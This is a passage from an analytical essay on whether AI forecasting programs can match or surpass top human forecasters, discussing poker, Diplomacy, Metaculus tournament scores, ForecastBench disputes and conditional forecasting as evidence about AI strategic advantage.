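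However, the irreducible part depends on what the forecaster knows. A candidate may seem to have a 70% chance of winning to someone who reads the national news, and a 95% chance to someone who has also read every local poll. An AI that found more of the relevant facts could therefore do better than the apparent limit. It would gain less in a crisis that depends on what one leader has privately decided.

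### What poker and Diplomacy suggest

Luck decides most individual poker hands, and professionals had been studying the game for decades, but the program Pluribus beat them as a group. So even when chance heavily affects results, the best people aren't necessarily near the limit of skill.

Barak and Edelman say the real world is less predictable than "chess or even poker". Poker's luck has known probabilities, and every hand starts with a fresh shuffle, so a bad card in one hand doesn't change which cards come in the next. In a war, one lucky shot can kill a commander and alter every battle that follows. Poker shows that luck can leave room for better play, but it doesn't test whether this holds when chance events affect a long chain of later ones.

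It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for tasks where human limitations are severe, because people are bad at randomising their play in exact proportions. The same weakness made Boston's port patrols predictable before PROTECT, so at least that part of security work had room to improve on human practice.

Diplomacy is closer to the world Barak and Edelman describe, because its seven players keep reacting to one another. Cicero did well at the game, more through its moves than its talking. It made a new plan each turn instead of following an intricate long-term one.

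The weakness in Barak and Edelman's argument is that winning a long contest may not require long-range prediction. A strategist can gain repeatedly from better short-range judgement, even if the distant future is unpredictable. A company whose decisions made it grow 1% more each month than a rival of the same initial size would be 82% larger than that rival after five years, even if nobody in it could see more than a month ahead.

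Barak and Edelman could reply that a human leader with AI advisers would get the same monthly advantage. That is their main comparison, and a fair one, but the human may stop contributing. They note that teams of people and chess programs regularly beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, presumably because the person would have nothing to add. Chess has a fixed goal, though, while a leader would still have to decide what a company or country should aim for.

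### Winning through speed and numbers

An AI whose judgement is no better than an expert's could still have an advantage because it can make many more judgements. Alexander asked FutureSearch's forecasting program whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It estimated the chance at 7% and cited 212 sources. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. A program from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, one of the few people with unusually accurate forecasting records, gave 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

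The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Alexander thinks much of this kind of success comes from speed and diligence. A skilled person may need hours to find one badly priced bet and work out the odds, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because his AI had taken most of the easy money and similar programs were competing for the rest. An advantage in speed may also shrink in business or war once both sides have it.

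Adding more forecasters doesn't always help. In a tournament in the summer of 2026, the combined forecasts of all 274 programs were much worse than those of the best ten. A thousand copies of one model could monitor a thousand places at once, but might all make the same mistake about a rival.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting competitions come closest to directly measuring judgement about the open world. The questions concern real elections, wars and companies, and actual outcomes determine the answers. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks professional forecasters and AI programs the same questions and hides the professionals' answers from the programs. It then compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with the combined forecasts of about ten of the best programs.

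In the spring 2026 tournament, the two teams had 99 questions in common. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported the next round. A score of zero in the table means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | AI team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
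| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The programs fell further behind the professionals in the first half of 2025 but had nearly caught up by the spring of 2026. The change since then is too small to mean anything. The latest gap has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be as much as six points in either direction. The best individual players were still human, and four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every program in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

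Programs have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition of about fifty questions. In July 2026, forecasters on the site gave a 15% chance that a program would win the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a program called laertes was leading on 20 August, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won for the first time. A win over fifty questions involves a lot of luck, and the program that came third in the spring was in 40th place partway through the summer.

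The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with Preseen.

A second, more disputed comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and superforecasters on questions about data series, such as interest rates, and on questions from prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these came from the company Cassi AI.

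Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raised several serious objections, but Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it provides clients with superforecasters' predictions. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute needs a statistical adjustment to compare them with today's programs, and it admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although experiments have found that teams who discuss their forecasts do better.

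Another objection is that a program can do well on the market questions by repeating the market's price. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the market's prices by August, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. The market questions are therefore a poor test of whether programs or superforecasters have judgement of their own.

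Good Judgment says people beat the market at forecasting the US central bank's decisions on interest rates. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s and an AI system tested by the Financial Times sometimes put it below 90%. The bank did cut rates, but a single meeting is weak evidence, since a forecaster who is always certain will sometimes be right.

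The Metaculus results are more convincing because the professionals forecast in the same season as the programs. They suggest that the best AI systems and the best people are roughly equal on questions that resolve within a few months. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance, but there is better evidence that it equals top human performance than that it exceeds it.

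### Whether the human level is a limit

AI has matched human forecasters without clearly surpassing them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be false. For forecasting, only "soon to be false" could be right.

The evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is stronger. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, AI raised people's donations from a £1 bonus by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did. But giving away part of a pound barely goes against a person's interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor probably had larger sacrifices in mind.

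Alexander treats forecasting as a test of their whole argument. If AI levels off at about the skill of the best human forecasters, there may be something special about that level. If it keeps improving, it may also surpass people at other skills. At the rate he gives for recent progress, programs should be well ahead of the best human forecasters by mid-2027.

However, a pause in the programs' progress at the human level could have two explanations. It may be impossible to predict these events any better. Or the programs may have learned to reason only about as well as people do, because they learned from human writing and read the same news and market prices as everyone else. In that case, training them on the outcomes of past questions might improve their predictions further.

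The scores don't show which of these explanations is right. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, reported an average Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5. If the superforecasters' probabilities were typically ten percentage points away from the true ones, a perfect forecaster with the same information would score about 0.071. If their probabilities were exactly right, no forecaster with that information could expect to do better than 0.081. Nobody knows the true probability of a coup or an election result, so the only way to show that better forecasting is possible is for a forecaster to beat the best people consistently.

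### Forecasts that depend on a choice

Even a clear win in these competitions would reveal little about the conditional forecasts a strategist needs, because most of the questions don't depend on anyone's choice of action. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. Experts at the institute told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at such questions.

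Even a correct conditional forecast may not separate cause from effect, since voters may turn to the opposition because the economy is already bad. Alexander suggests that a program could make separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. He knows of a company that tries something similar, but no study of how well it works.

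The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what difference the change made. These tests could show whether AI understands cause and effect in a complicated contest, but not how well it would do in a real one, which nobody can replay.

Forecasters also struggle with events that have few precedents. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Strategists often try to surprise their rivals, so they may create the kind of event that forecasters handle worst.

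The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament were about events between January and May 2026, while Barak and Edelman's argument is about plans that take years. Equal performance over a few months fits their view, because they expect AI to be most useful over short and medium periods. It also fits Bostrom's view if a long campaign is mostly a series of decisions that each require looking a few months ahead.
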